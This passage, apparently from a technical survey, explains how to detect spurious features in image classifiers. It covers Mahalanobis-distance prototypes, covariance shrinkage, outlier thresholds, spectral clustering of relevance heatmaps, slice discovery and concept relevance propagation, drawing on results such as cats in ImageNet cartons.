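Each prototype needs its own covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The vectors from $n$ images can vary in at most $n-1$ directions around their mean. If $n-1$ is less than 512, the estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions and the matrix has no inverse. Computing the Mahalanobis distance would then mean dividing by zero for any new image that deviates in one of those directions. Even ImageNet, with about 1,300 training images in a typical class, leaves only about 160 per prototype when there are eight. During fitting, a Gaussian can also collapse onto a few points, which makes the likelihood infinite.

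Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance is computed from few examples. They used the Mahalanobis distance, on vectors with 768 entries, to recognise chatbot requests outside the classes known to a text classifier. They trained the classifier on five examples per class, 60 in total. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, detection scored 85.0 when they computed the covariance from those 60 examples and 98.9 when they computed it from about 30,000, without training the classifier further. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples.

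Since extra data is often unavailable, they also tried three replacements for the standard estimate. One keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, meaning the variance of each entry, and sets all covariances to zero. The other two use shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the average variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{n}\, I$$

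Here $n$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction with no observed variation receives a tenth of the average variance instead of zero. The Ledoit-Wolf method uses the data to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimizes the expected squared error in the covariance matrix.

| Covariance estimate | 15 examples, 3 classes | 1,500 examples, 150 classes |
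|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| Diagonal only | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Shrinkage, Ledoit-Wolf | 94.9 | 96.0 |

The columns come from different datasets, so only values within a column can be compared fairly. With 15 examples, every replacement is far better than the standard estimate. With 1,500, the standard estimate is about as good as the replacements, except the diagonal one, which is slightly worse because it ignores correlations. These are text data, but the algebra is the same for concept relevance vectors, and shrinkage looks like the safest default.

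Another remedy is to share one covariance matrix among clusters. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) pool the deviations from every class mean into one matrix and then apply Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. Pooling provides more data for the estimate, but it assumes that all clusters have the same shape.

One can also reduce the number of dimensions first. *Flow-based conditional cardiac anatomy generation for virtual cohorts* (2026), which screens computer models of hearts for distorted shapes, keeps the principal components that explain 99% of the variance. This is risky when searching for spurious features, because a feature that appears in only a few images contributes little to the total variance and may be lost with the discarded 1%.

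Euclidean distance does not require a covariance estimate, but a poor estimate can still be useful if the software stabilises it. On CUB-200, a bird dataset with about 30 training images per class, Dreyer and colleagues found that the mixture's likelihood was slightly better than Euclidean distance at detecting images from other datasets, averaging 98.0 against 97.1.

### Deciding how far is too far

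If the vectors around a prototype follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution, and a table gives the threshold. Interpreting a distance requires knowing the number of dimensions, because the threshold depends on it. With two concepts, 99% of ordinary images lie within a distance of 3.0, so image B is clearly outside. With 512 concepts, the corresponding distance is about 24, and even an average image lies at about 22.6.

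The same calculation shows how this distance can miss spurious features. Suppose an image is ordinary in 511 concepts but seven standard deviations too high in one, like the cat faces in image B. This adds 49 to a squared distance that averages 512, while the 99% threshold is about 589, so only about one such image in five would cross it. With ten dimensions, the threshold is 23, and nearly all such images would cross it. This is a good reason to reduce the number of dimensions, provided the relevant concept is kept, and to check the difference vector for single entries that are many standard deviations from zero.

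Real relevance vectors are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, so the table may give the wrong rate of false alarms. The heart study used a threshold so extreme that an ordinary shape would cross it once in ten trillion cases if the Gaussian assumption held, yet it removed 66 of 2,274 shapes. The researchers chose this threshold to remove only the worst distortions, so milder ones remain.

A simpler rule is to flag a fixed share of the images. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) demonstrates this on 1,000 light spectra by flagging the 1% with the lowest log-likelihood. As the textbook notes, the rule always flags the same share, so it yields ten candidates whether the data contain no real anomalies or a hundred.

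For new predictions, it is better to set the threshold on images that played no part in fitting the mixture, since a mixture usually fits its own data too well. Lee and colleagues use a rank. If $S$ is the score of the new prediction and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the scores of $m$ held-out images, with low scores meaning unusual, then

$$u = \frac{1 + \#\{i : r_i \le S\}}{m+1}$$

The analyst flags the prediction if $u$ is at most a threshold such as 0.01. This limits the chance of flagging an ordinary image to 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the held-out images and the new image come from the same source under the same conditions. Images used to train the network may not meet this condition.

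The rank is always at least $1/(m+1)$. With 50 held-out images, its minimum is about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag nothing. Random numbers can fill the gaps between ranks, but Deng and Fu (2026) conclude in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that this does not generally replace a larger held-out sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) addresses how false alarms accumulate over many tests. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 ordinary predictions produce about 100 false alarms.

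Held-out images can be used to control false alarms but not misses. Measuring how many anomalies a threshold misses requires known anomalies, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains. Someone looking for an unknown spurious feature has none. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) had labelled examples of damaged mouse liver, so they could cap the share of missed damage and then minimise false alarms. Their system classified 0.16% of damaged tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as damaged.

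Graf and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each class, because typical distances differed greatly between classes. Lee and colleagues show the benefit in a simulation of two groups whose ordinary scores differ. A single threshold flagged ordinary cases at different rates in the two groups and detected no outliers in one of them. Comparing each case only with its own group raised the detection score from 71 to 92, on the same scale from 50 to 100.

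Prototypes can differ in the same way. If one prototype has twice the spread of another in all 512 concepts, the log-likelihood at its centre is 355 lower, while moving seven standard deviations from the centre in one concept lowers it by only 24.5. A single likelihood threshold would then mostly flag images from the wider cluster. Ranking images within each prototype corrects this, but it leaves fewer held-out images for setting each threshold. Also, once cats in cartons have their own prototype, this ranking compares them only with each other.

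The held-out set usually includes images with the spurious feature too, and a strict threshold can miss many of them. If 52 of 1,300 images in a class show a band-aid, a threshold that flags 1% of the class selects 13 images and misses at least 39 of the 52. This can be acceptable for a first search, because a handful of similar images may be enough to reveal the feature. A 5% threshold selects 65 images, which makes a group of similar images more likely to appear but also leaves more ordinary images to sort through.

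## Grouping atypical predictions into clusters

Predictions can be atypical for many reasons. An image may be badly lit, mislabelled, or simply at the extreme of normal variation. A network learns to rely on a spurious feature, such as a watermark, only if enough training images of the class contain it, so the analyst looks for groups of predictions that are atypical in the same way.

A shared feature is also easier to identify in a group than in a single image. One odd horse photograph may differ from the rest in lighting, breed, background and camera angle. If twenty odd photographs differ from one another in all those respects but every one has a tag, the tag is the obvious candidate. The analyst can then check whether the feature appears in the group more often than chance would predict. In the earlier band-aid example, 4% of the class had a band-aid, so if 65 images were picked at random,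 about two or three of them would have one. If 20 of the 65 flagged images have one, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Scoring images one by one can fail. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues added a small patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and trained a network on them. They scored each aeroplane picture by how far its activations lay from the class average, along the direction in which the class varied most. The score detected the patched pictures barely better than chance. It worked perfectly on a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds the patch to pictures of other things and relabels them as aeroplanes. Those pictures are easier to detect because they show something else, such as a cat, while a patched aeroplane still looks mostly like the rest of its class. The test used activations instead of relevance,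 and the network was only 49% accurate, so the result does not show that every individual score would do as badly.

### Why the analysis covers one class at a time

Pahde and colleagues analyse one class at a time because clustering the predictions of all classes together would mostly reproduce the classes. Different classes can also have different artefacts. In their skin lesion data, the clusters revealed rulers in the melanoma class, band-aids among ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markers in benign keratosis.

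Analysing each class separately splits an artefact that appears in several classes across several analyses. One of the watermarks that Anders and colleagues found in ImageNet's "carton" class also appears in other classes. An analyst who finds an artefact in one class should therefore look for it in the others.

### How SpRAy forms clusters

SpRAy clusters all the images of a class, so it does not need a list of flagged predictions. An unusual way of deciding appears as a small or well-separated cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues first compute an LRP heatmap for each image. They then shrink each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell, so every image is represented by 400 numbers whatever its original size. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

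The next step is to build a graph in which each image is a point with links to the images whose heatmaps are most similar. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images, or about 7 for a class of 1,000. Two images have a link if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. The matrix $W$ has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains each image's number of links, and the *graph Laplacian* is

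$$L = D - W$$

This matrix is useful because of what happens when one assigns a number $f_i$ to each image:

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{links } i\text{–}j} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The sum is small when linked images have similar numbers. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, the sum is zero for any assignment that gives every image in the first piece one number and every image in the second piece another. An eigenvector of $L$ is an assignment $f$ for which $Lf = \lambda f$, and if it has length one, the sum equals its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of separate pieces.

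Real clusters usually have a few links between them. The table shows how such links affect six images in two groups of three, where each image is linked to the other two in its group.

| Links between the two groups | Eigenvalues of $L$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| One | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Three, one for each image | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 |

With one link, the second eigenvalue rises above zero but stays far below the third. The jump between them is an *eigengap*, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of clusters, here two. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so the sign alone separates the groups. With three links, only the first eigenvalue is near zero, and the images count as one cluster.

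For a real class, the analyst takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, describes each image by its entries in them, and then clusters the images with an ordinary method such as k-means. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of the Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which makes eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes.

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. For the raw photographs and the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the second eigenvalue to decide which of the twenty classes to inspect first. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had the lowest second eigenvalue, followed by boats, which the classifier recognised by the water.

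The eigenvalues can be misleading when the images themselves form clusters. The raw aeroplane photographs had low second and third eigenvalues because many show planes against a clear blue sky and others show planes on the ground. A cluster of heatmaps may reflect such a division, so the analyst should compute the eigenvalues for the raw images too. The heatmaps were still needed to show that the network was using the padding at the edges.

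Second, the gap disappears when clusters overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew points from four bell-shaped distributions whose centres were 2 units apart. The eigenvalues clearly indicated four clusters at standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, but not at 0.8. A spurious feature that slightly changes the relevance may therefore leave no visible gap. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy was reliable only for simple, clearly separable features.

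### Two-dimensional plots and density clustering

Another approach is to plot the predictions in two dimensions, usually with t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar vectors close together, and look for separate groups of points. The analyst can select a group by hand or apply *density clustering*, which finds regions where points are crowded together. Unlike k-means, density clustering does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points unassigned.

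*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for checking object detectors, uses UMAP to reduce descriptions of the detector's mistakes to ten dimensions. It then clusters them with HDBSCAN, a density-based method, and discards isolated mistakes as noise. Ten dimensions are too many to plot, but they preserve more of the original structure than two.

A flat map of a high-dimensional space has to distort distances. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while in 512 dimensions 513 points can, so four clusters that all differ equally cannot appear that way on the map. Both t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve close neighbours, so the distance between two clusters on the map is a poor measure of how different they are. Both methods also adjust to local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size.

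In t-SNE, the perplexity parameter sets roughly how many neighbours each point has, and a low value can break an even cloud of points into islands. A different random start can also move the islands around. An analyst should redraw the map with several settings and starts, and check that the images in an island are closer to one another in the original vectors than to other images.

A map that matches a clustering only weakly confirms the clusters if both come from the same data. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their t-SNE maps from the neighbour graph they had used for clustering, and Anders and colleagues computed theirs from the eigenvectors. The cluster labels therefore closely match the islands on the maps, but any mistake in the graph affects both the labels and the maps.

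### Clustering heatmaps or inner-layer relevance

The same methods work on heatmaps and on concept relevance vectors, but they can produce different clusters. For example, if two images show rulers in different places, the rulers' relevance falls in mostly different heatmap cells. Pooling an inner layer's relevance over all positions removes this difference if the same units respond to both rulers.

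This fits the melanoma comparison by Pahde and colleagues, described earlier, in which the microscope circle formed a cluster in both the heatmap and inner-layer analyses, but the rulers did so only in the inner-layer analysis. Pahde and colleagues had added the circle to 20% of the melanoma images, while the rulers were already in the data. For the inner-layer analysis, they used the relevance after the third of ResNet-50's four main blocks and compared images by cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the vectors but not their length. The inner-layer cluster for the circle was more varied than the heatmap cluster, and they found a separate cluster for another type of black circle.

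Inner-layer clustering can also reveal artefacts that aren't confined to one part of the image, such as a change in brightness. When Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, the brightened images formed a clear outlying cluster in a late layer of VGG-16.

However, inner layers are not always better. Anders and colleagues clustered the relevance at the input and in several inner layers of VGG-16, and measured how well the clusters separated. For the ImageNet classes "laptop" and "mountain bike", separation was best at the input. The most distinct laptop cluster showed the same computer, drawn from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on its lid. The mountain bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark. In both cases, the artefact looks nearly the same in every picture, so its position is useful information. For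 "swimming trunks", separation was best in an inner layer, where one cluster consisted of pictures of bare male upper bodies, which vary far more than a border does. Clustering at both the input and inner layers is therefore safer than choosing one in advance.

### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for twenty classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a score based on Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction along which clusters are far apart compared with their own spread. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of cluster $c$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all the images, the two kinds of spread are

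$$S_b = \sum_c (\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top \qquad S_w = \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (x_i - \mu_c)(x_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ contains image $i$'s entries in the eigenvectors. The separability along a direction $v$ is the ratio $v^\top S_b v \,/\, v^\top S_w v$, and the analysis finds the direction with the highest ratio. The right number of clusters is unknown, so the class score $\tau$ is an average over several clusterings.

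In this formula, $S_b$ counts each cluster once, however many images it contains, so the ratio favours small clusters far from a large one. Suppose two clusters lie 10 units apart on a line and each has a variance of 1. The ratio is 0.50 with 50 images in each cluster, and 0.82 with 90 in one and 10 in the other. This preference suits the search for a minority of images that the model treats differently.

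Anders and colleagues first tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they made a dataset in which 20% of that digit's images had a distinctive colour and all other images stayed white. They trained one network on each dataset and clustered the relevance of the affected digit into two groups. They kept the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separate because adding them could have hidden a difference in colour. To see how much each network relied on the colour, they measured its accuracy after colouring every validation image.

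The affected digit had a high separability score in six of the ten datasets (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9). In all of these except 1, accuracy fell below 30% on coloured images, compared with 98% to 99% on clean ones, so these networks relied heavily on colour. The networks for 2 and 4 had learned the colour barely or not at all, and their scores were low. The score for 8 was close to zero even though the network tended to classify coloured digits as 8, so the method missed a spurious feature there. The score for 1 was high, but the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

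For ImageNet, they ranked all 1,000 classes and inspected the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged by eye whether each class probably had an artefact. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artefact. The clusters they examined included garbage trucks with a watermark and stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins whose heads contributed to the prediction.

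In the other two sets, the ranking was close to chance, which Anders and colleagues attribute to the small number of artefacts there. The random set matters most for using the score to rule classes out, because it was not limited to extreme scores. Some classes in the bottom 20 also had likely artefacts, so the score can help decide where to look first, but a class with a low score may still contain artefacts.

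A high value does not prove a fault either. To find out which cluster contributed most to a class's score, Anders and colleagues recomputed the score with one cluster left out at a time. Among 32 clusters for "swimming trunks", the two with the largest contributions showed valid swimming trunks, so an analyst who inspected only the top cluster would have missed the bare upper bodies, which came third.

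### Why methods that group errors find different problems

A separate line of research groups a model's mistakes. Its researchers call a set of images with a common attribute a *slice*, and the search for slices on which a model performs badly *slice discovery*. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe each image with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and fit a Gaussian mixture that also includes the true label $y$ and the predicted label $\hat y$. The likelihood of an image with CLIP vector $z$ is

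$$\sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z \mid S_j)\, P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is a slice and $\gamma$ sets how much the labels count compared with the picture. A slice in which the true and predicted labels usually differ is a group of similar errors. Domino found the known slice in 36% of 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

In those settings that contained a spurious correlation, a simple baseline that sorts images only by true and predicted class beat Domino's mixture model. CLIP's advantage over the classifier's own activations was also much smaller there than in the other settings. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a model relying on a correlated feature is likely to represent that feature internally, which is also a reason to search inside the model.

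*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method for grouping images that are "wrong for the same reason". For each test image, InfEmbed estimates how much the loss (a measure of the model's error) would change if the model were retrained without a given training image. It then groups test images whose losses are affected by the same training images. InfEmbed beat Domino on correlation settings in all three kinds of data tested (photographs, medical images and brain recordings).

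The mathematics of InfEmbed shows why it is poor at grouping correct predictions. If one considers only the last layer, the similarity of two images is

$$(y - p)^\top (y' - p')\; x^\top x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their last-layer activations, $y$ and $y'$ their true labels, and $p$ and $p'$ the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for both images, the first factor is 0.0002. If it gives the correct class only 0.1, the factor is 1.62, which is 8,100 times as large. Confidently correct images therefore all have vectors near zero, whatever feature made the model confident.

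Domino can include correct predictions in its slices, but its users look for slices with low accuracy. VISLIX forms clusters only from false alarms and missed objects, then adds nearby correct detections to calculate how badly the detector performs on each cluster. None of these methods would draw attention to horse photographs that a classifier labels correctly because of a copyright tag.

Clusters of atypical predictions can reveal that a model depends on a spurious feature if the test data include images where the feature misleads the model. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite models that detect collapsed lungs by the chest drains used in treatment. These models make errors on collapsed lungs without drains, so the analyst has to notice that drains are absent from the group. Wang and colleagues planted a tag, a stripe or a blur in all the training X-rays of one age group but left the test images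 clean. Each time, the worst-performing slice consisted of that age group, and about 80% of the training images that most harmed predictions on that slice had the planted signal. If the test X-rays had contained the same signal, the model would probably have classified them correctly and left no errors to group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the validation data must contain the kind of error one wants to find.

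Ordinary validation data often contain too few such errors to form a meaningful cluster. For example, the classifier made only two mistakes on Delzer and Bender's validation images.

When varied test data are available, grouping errors is also worthwhile because it finds problems unrelated to spurious features. In a collection of news articles, InfEmbed isolated 139 texts on which a classifier was only 3% accurate. Most were about technology companies and had the label "science/technology", but the classifier predicted "business". Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong. People still have to interpret such groups, and Yan and colleagues warn that even experts can explain them inconsistently.

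## Seeing what a cluster has in common

The pictures in a cluster often have several things in common, but the network may have used only one of them. The concept relevance vectors narrow down which one.

The analyst subtracts the nearest prototype from each prediction in the cluster and averages the difference vectors. Averaging favours concepts that the whole group overuses. If one image in twenty overuses a concept by 0.30 and the others use it normally, the average is 0.015. If all twenty overuse a concept by 0.10, the average is 0.10. For each of the concepts with the largest averages, the analyst looks at reference images to identify it, then at concept heatmaps of the cluster's images to locate it.

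The nearest prototype may itself be odd, so its images are worth checking first. In an example from Dreyer and colleagues, a ResNet-18 correctly recognised a "tiger cat", a kind of striped house cat, asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. The nearest prototype showed real tigers, because many tiger photographs had been mislabelled as this ImageNet class. The network used cat-like and jaguar-like concepts more for this photograph than for the tigers. The blanket may explain the jaguar-like concepts, but the cat-like ones are expected for a cat.

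### How a concept heatmap works

An ordinary heatmap shows where the relevance lies, but not which feature the network recognised there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, where the heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap does not show whether the network used the colour or the shape of the eye and stripe, or how much they mattered compared with the plumage.

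Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), makes a separate heatmap for each concept. It runs the LRP backward pass as usual from the class score down to the layer of interest. There it keeps the relevance of the chosen units, sets the relevance of all other units in the layer to zero, and continues down to the pixels. Leaving out the small constant $\varepsilon$, the rule at that layer is

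$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the others. In layers where the analyst has chosen no units, all the relevance passes through.

The earlier flamingo example had three units and two positions. If each position passes its relevance to the matching half of the picture, the heatmaps are:

| Heatmap | Left half | Right half | Total |
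|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Pink feathers only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaves only | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Open sky only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary heatmap is the sum of the concept heatmaps. In the left half, it does not show that leaves count against "flamingo", because the feathers outweigh them. Each concept heatmap sums to that concept's entry in the relevance vector before normalisation, so it shows where in the image the entry comes from.

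For the flicker, CRP located "red spot" and "black eyes" concepts on the head, two "dots" concepts on the body, and a concept for longer dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, which one would not have guessed from the ordinary heatmap.

The analyst can also pick a region of the image, such as a suspicious-looking corner, and rank the concepts by their total relevance within it. If a concept remains unclear, CRP can trace its relevance to units in the layer below. In a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced an "animal on branch" concept to lower units for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers.

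### Choosing reference images by relevance

A concept heatmap shows where a unit contributed, but the analyst still needs to know what the unit responds to. The traditional approach is to look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximisation, which instead selects the images in which the unit contributed most to a class score. For a unit with activation $z_i(x)$ and relevance $R_i(x \mid y)$ at position $i$ of image $x$, the two approaches rank images by

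$$\sum_i z_i(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i R_i(x \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the class. (Both also have a version that uses the highest value at any position instead of the sum.) CRP then helps to crop each reference image to the part that mattered for the concept and darken the rest.

The two rankings can differ because a network does not use everything it detects. Achtibat and colleagues examined four units of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. Their activations were partly similar on a picture of a remote control, but the two units for round buttons counted towards "remote control", the unit for keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the keyboard unit counted towards "laptop" and the round-button units counted against it.

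Relevance also depends on the class, so one unit can have a different set of reference images for each class, which is important when the unit has several uses. Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that contributed to "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other classes by responding to the thin white lettering of a watermark. The same unit responded to whiskers for "puma" and to the web for "spider web". An analyst who saw only the whiskers and webs would probably consider the unit harmless, so the reference images should come from the class under review.

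To test whether these explanations help people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, only one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They assigned 25 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each explanation method. The participants saw explanations for images with the border and decided whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

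| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Four kinds of ordinary heatmap did worse than CRP: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP. The participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than chance. Participants rated CRP the least clear, perhaps because it shows more information.

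The participants already knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show how often people would notice an unknown one. Even with CRP, they wrongly blamed the border in about 27% of the cases where it had no effect.

### Cats in cartons

Dreyer and colleagues combined these tools to examine the "carton" class. They computed the concept relevance vectors of its training images in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and fitted a single Gaussian to them. They then drew a UMAP plot with each image coloured by its log-likelihood. One group of low-likelihood images showed cats sitting in cartons.

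The concept relevances showed that cat features counted towards "carton". The pictures alone do not show this. The network could have ignored the cats, or they could have lowered the score for "carton", since ImageNet has several classes for cats.

The network also gave these images a high probability of being cartons, so a reviewer who checked only uncertain predictions would have missed them. Grouping the network's errors would have missed them too, because "carton" was the correct label.

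When Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes instead of one, pictures of cats in cartons got their own prototype. As in the earlier invented example, each of these pictures then lies close to its nearest prototype, and its prediction no longer seems to rely too heavily on the cat.

To compare the eight prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues took the two most relevant concepts from each and listed how relevant each concept was to every prototype. The cat concepts stood out because they were highly relevant to only one prototype.

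The same comparison revealed other things that appear alongside the labelled object. One prototype for "white wolf" had high relevance for fence concepts, presumably because many of the wolves were photographed in zoos. For "tennis ball", two prototypes relied on dog concepts and a third on concepts related to people. The "bucket" class had a cat prototype.

These results show what contributed to the score according to LRP, but finding out whether the network would still recognise the carton without the cat requires a separate test.

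### When heatmaps mislead

A heatmap can be misleading even for an artefact with a clear location. Pahde and colleagues measured this by adding a black microscope circle to skin lesion images and a timestamp to images of the digestive tract, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to each artefact. They ran LRP backwards from a trained direction for each artefact and turned each heatmap into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold.

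The first reported measure is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls on the artefact. The second is the overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area shared by the computed mask and the true mask divided by the area covered by either. A perfect match scores 1.

| Network and layer | Circle: relevance on artefact | Circle: overlap | Timestamp: relevance on artefact | Timestamp: overlap |
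|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, layer 7 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, block 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, block 2 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, block 3 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

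The overlap reaches 0.68 for the timestamp but never exceeds 0.16 for the circle, because the heatmaps mark only the circle's border, as the example images show. If a true mask covers 1,000 pixels and the heatmap marks 160 of them and no other pixels, the overlap is 0.16 even though every marked pixel is correct.

The heatmap may accurately show what the network uses, despite the low overlap. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the features a network uses can differ from those a person would recognise, and the network may use only the edge of a black area. But a reviewer could mistake a thin arc beside a lesion for attention to the skin, and using the mask to cover the artefact would leave most of it visible.

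These figures may be optimistic for a first search, when the analyst does not yet have a trained direction.

Some artefacts, such as increased brightness, have no specific location in the image. In the earlier experiment by Pahde and colleagues, PCX assigned the brightened chest radiographs to a prototype with high relevance on two units of VGG-16. This grouping was correct, but the reference images for the two units were hard to interpret and did not clearly indicate brightness as the common feature.

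Blur has no location either, but it was easier to recognise. Dreyer and colleagues found units for blur in several ImageNet classes with many low-resolution pictures, including "milk can" and "Windsor tie". They also describe a blurry photograph of an ambulance that VGG-16 classified correctly but with an unusually low likelihood. The network had used a blur concept more, and a concept for the sides of buses with black windows less, than in the nearest prototype.

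If a cluster's heatmaps are diffuse and the reference images show unrelated objects, the shared feature may be a property of the whole image. The analyst can compare the cluster with ordinary images of the class on measurements such as average brightness, colour balance, sharpness and original image size.

Localisation is harder in vision transformers because the standard tools cannot be applied to them directly. Pahde and colleagues had to divide each image into patches of similar pixels and estimate each patch's contribution with SHAP. The resulting heatmap can only follow the outlines of the patches, which may not match those of the artefact.

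### Describing concepts in words

A layer can have hundreds of units, and looking at reference images for each one takes time, so several recent methods generate descriptions automatically. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) name individual units using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions.

SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 crops were enough for a stable average. CLIP can also turn text into vectors, so SemanticLens compares the unit with a list of possible labels and assigns the closest one, or none if nothing is close enough. An analyst can also type a term such as "watermark" and retrieve the units that match it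 best.

The developers used SemanticLens to find units tied to spurious correlations and the training images behind them. They also checked a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles. Units that match neither an expected valid concept nor an expected spurious one form a third group, where an unforeseen artefact might turn up.

Averaging can hide a second meaning. Suppose 25 of a unit's 30 crops show spider webs and five show watermarks, and CLIP represents the two by perpendicular vectors of equal length. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "spider web" and 0.20 with "watermark", so the unit is labelled "spider web". SemanticLens also selects images by activation across the whole dataset, so the label may describe the unit's most common use rather than its use in the class under review. An artefact also cannot be named if nobody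 thought to include it in the fixed list of labels.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes what a classifier associates with a whole class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a prompt, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class. Two language-model agents use the score to revise the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. UNBOX also tests individual words from successful prompts and keeps the five that produce the highest scores. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so one class can take four hours.

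Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They compared the words it produced with the class name, keywords from captions of the training images, and the validation images. CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which label individual units, had access to the network's weights and to images. Each cell gives the ResNet-50 score followed by the transformer score, and higher is better.

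| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

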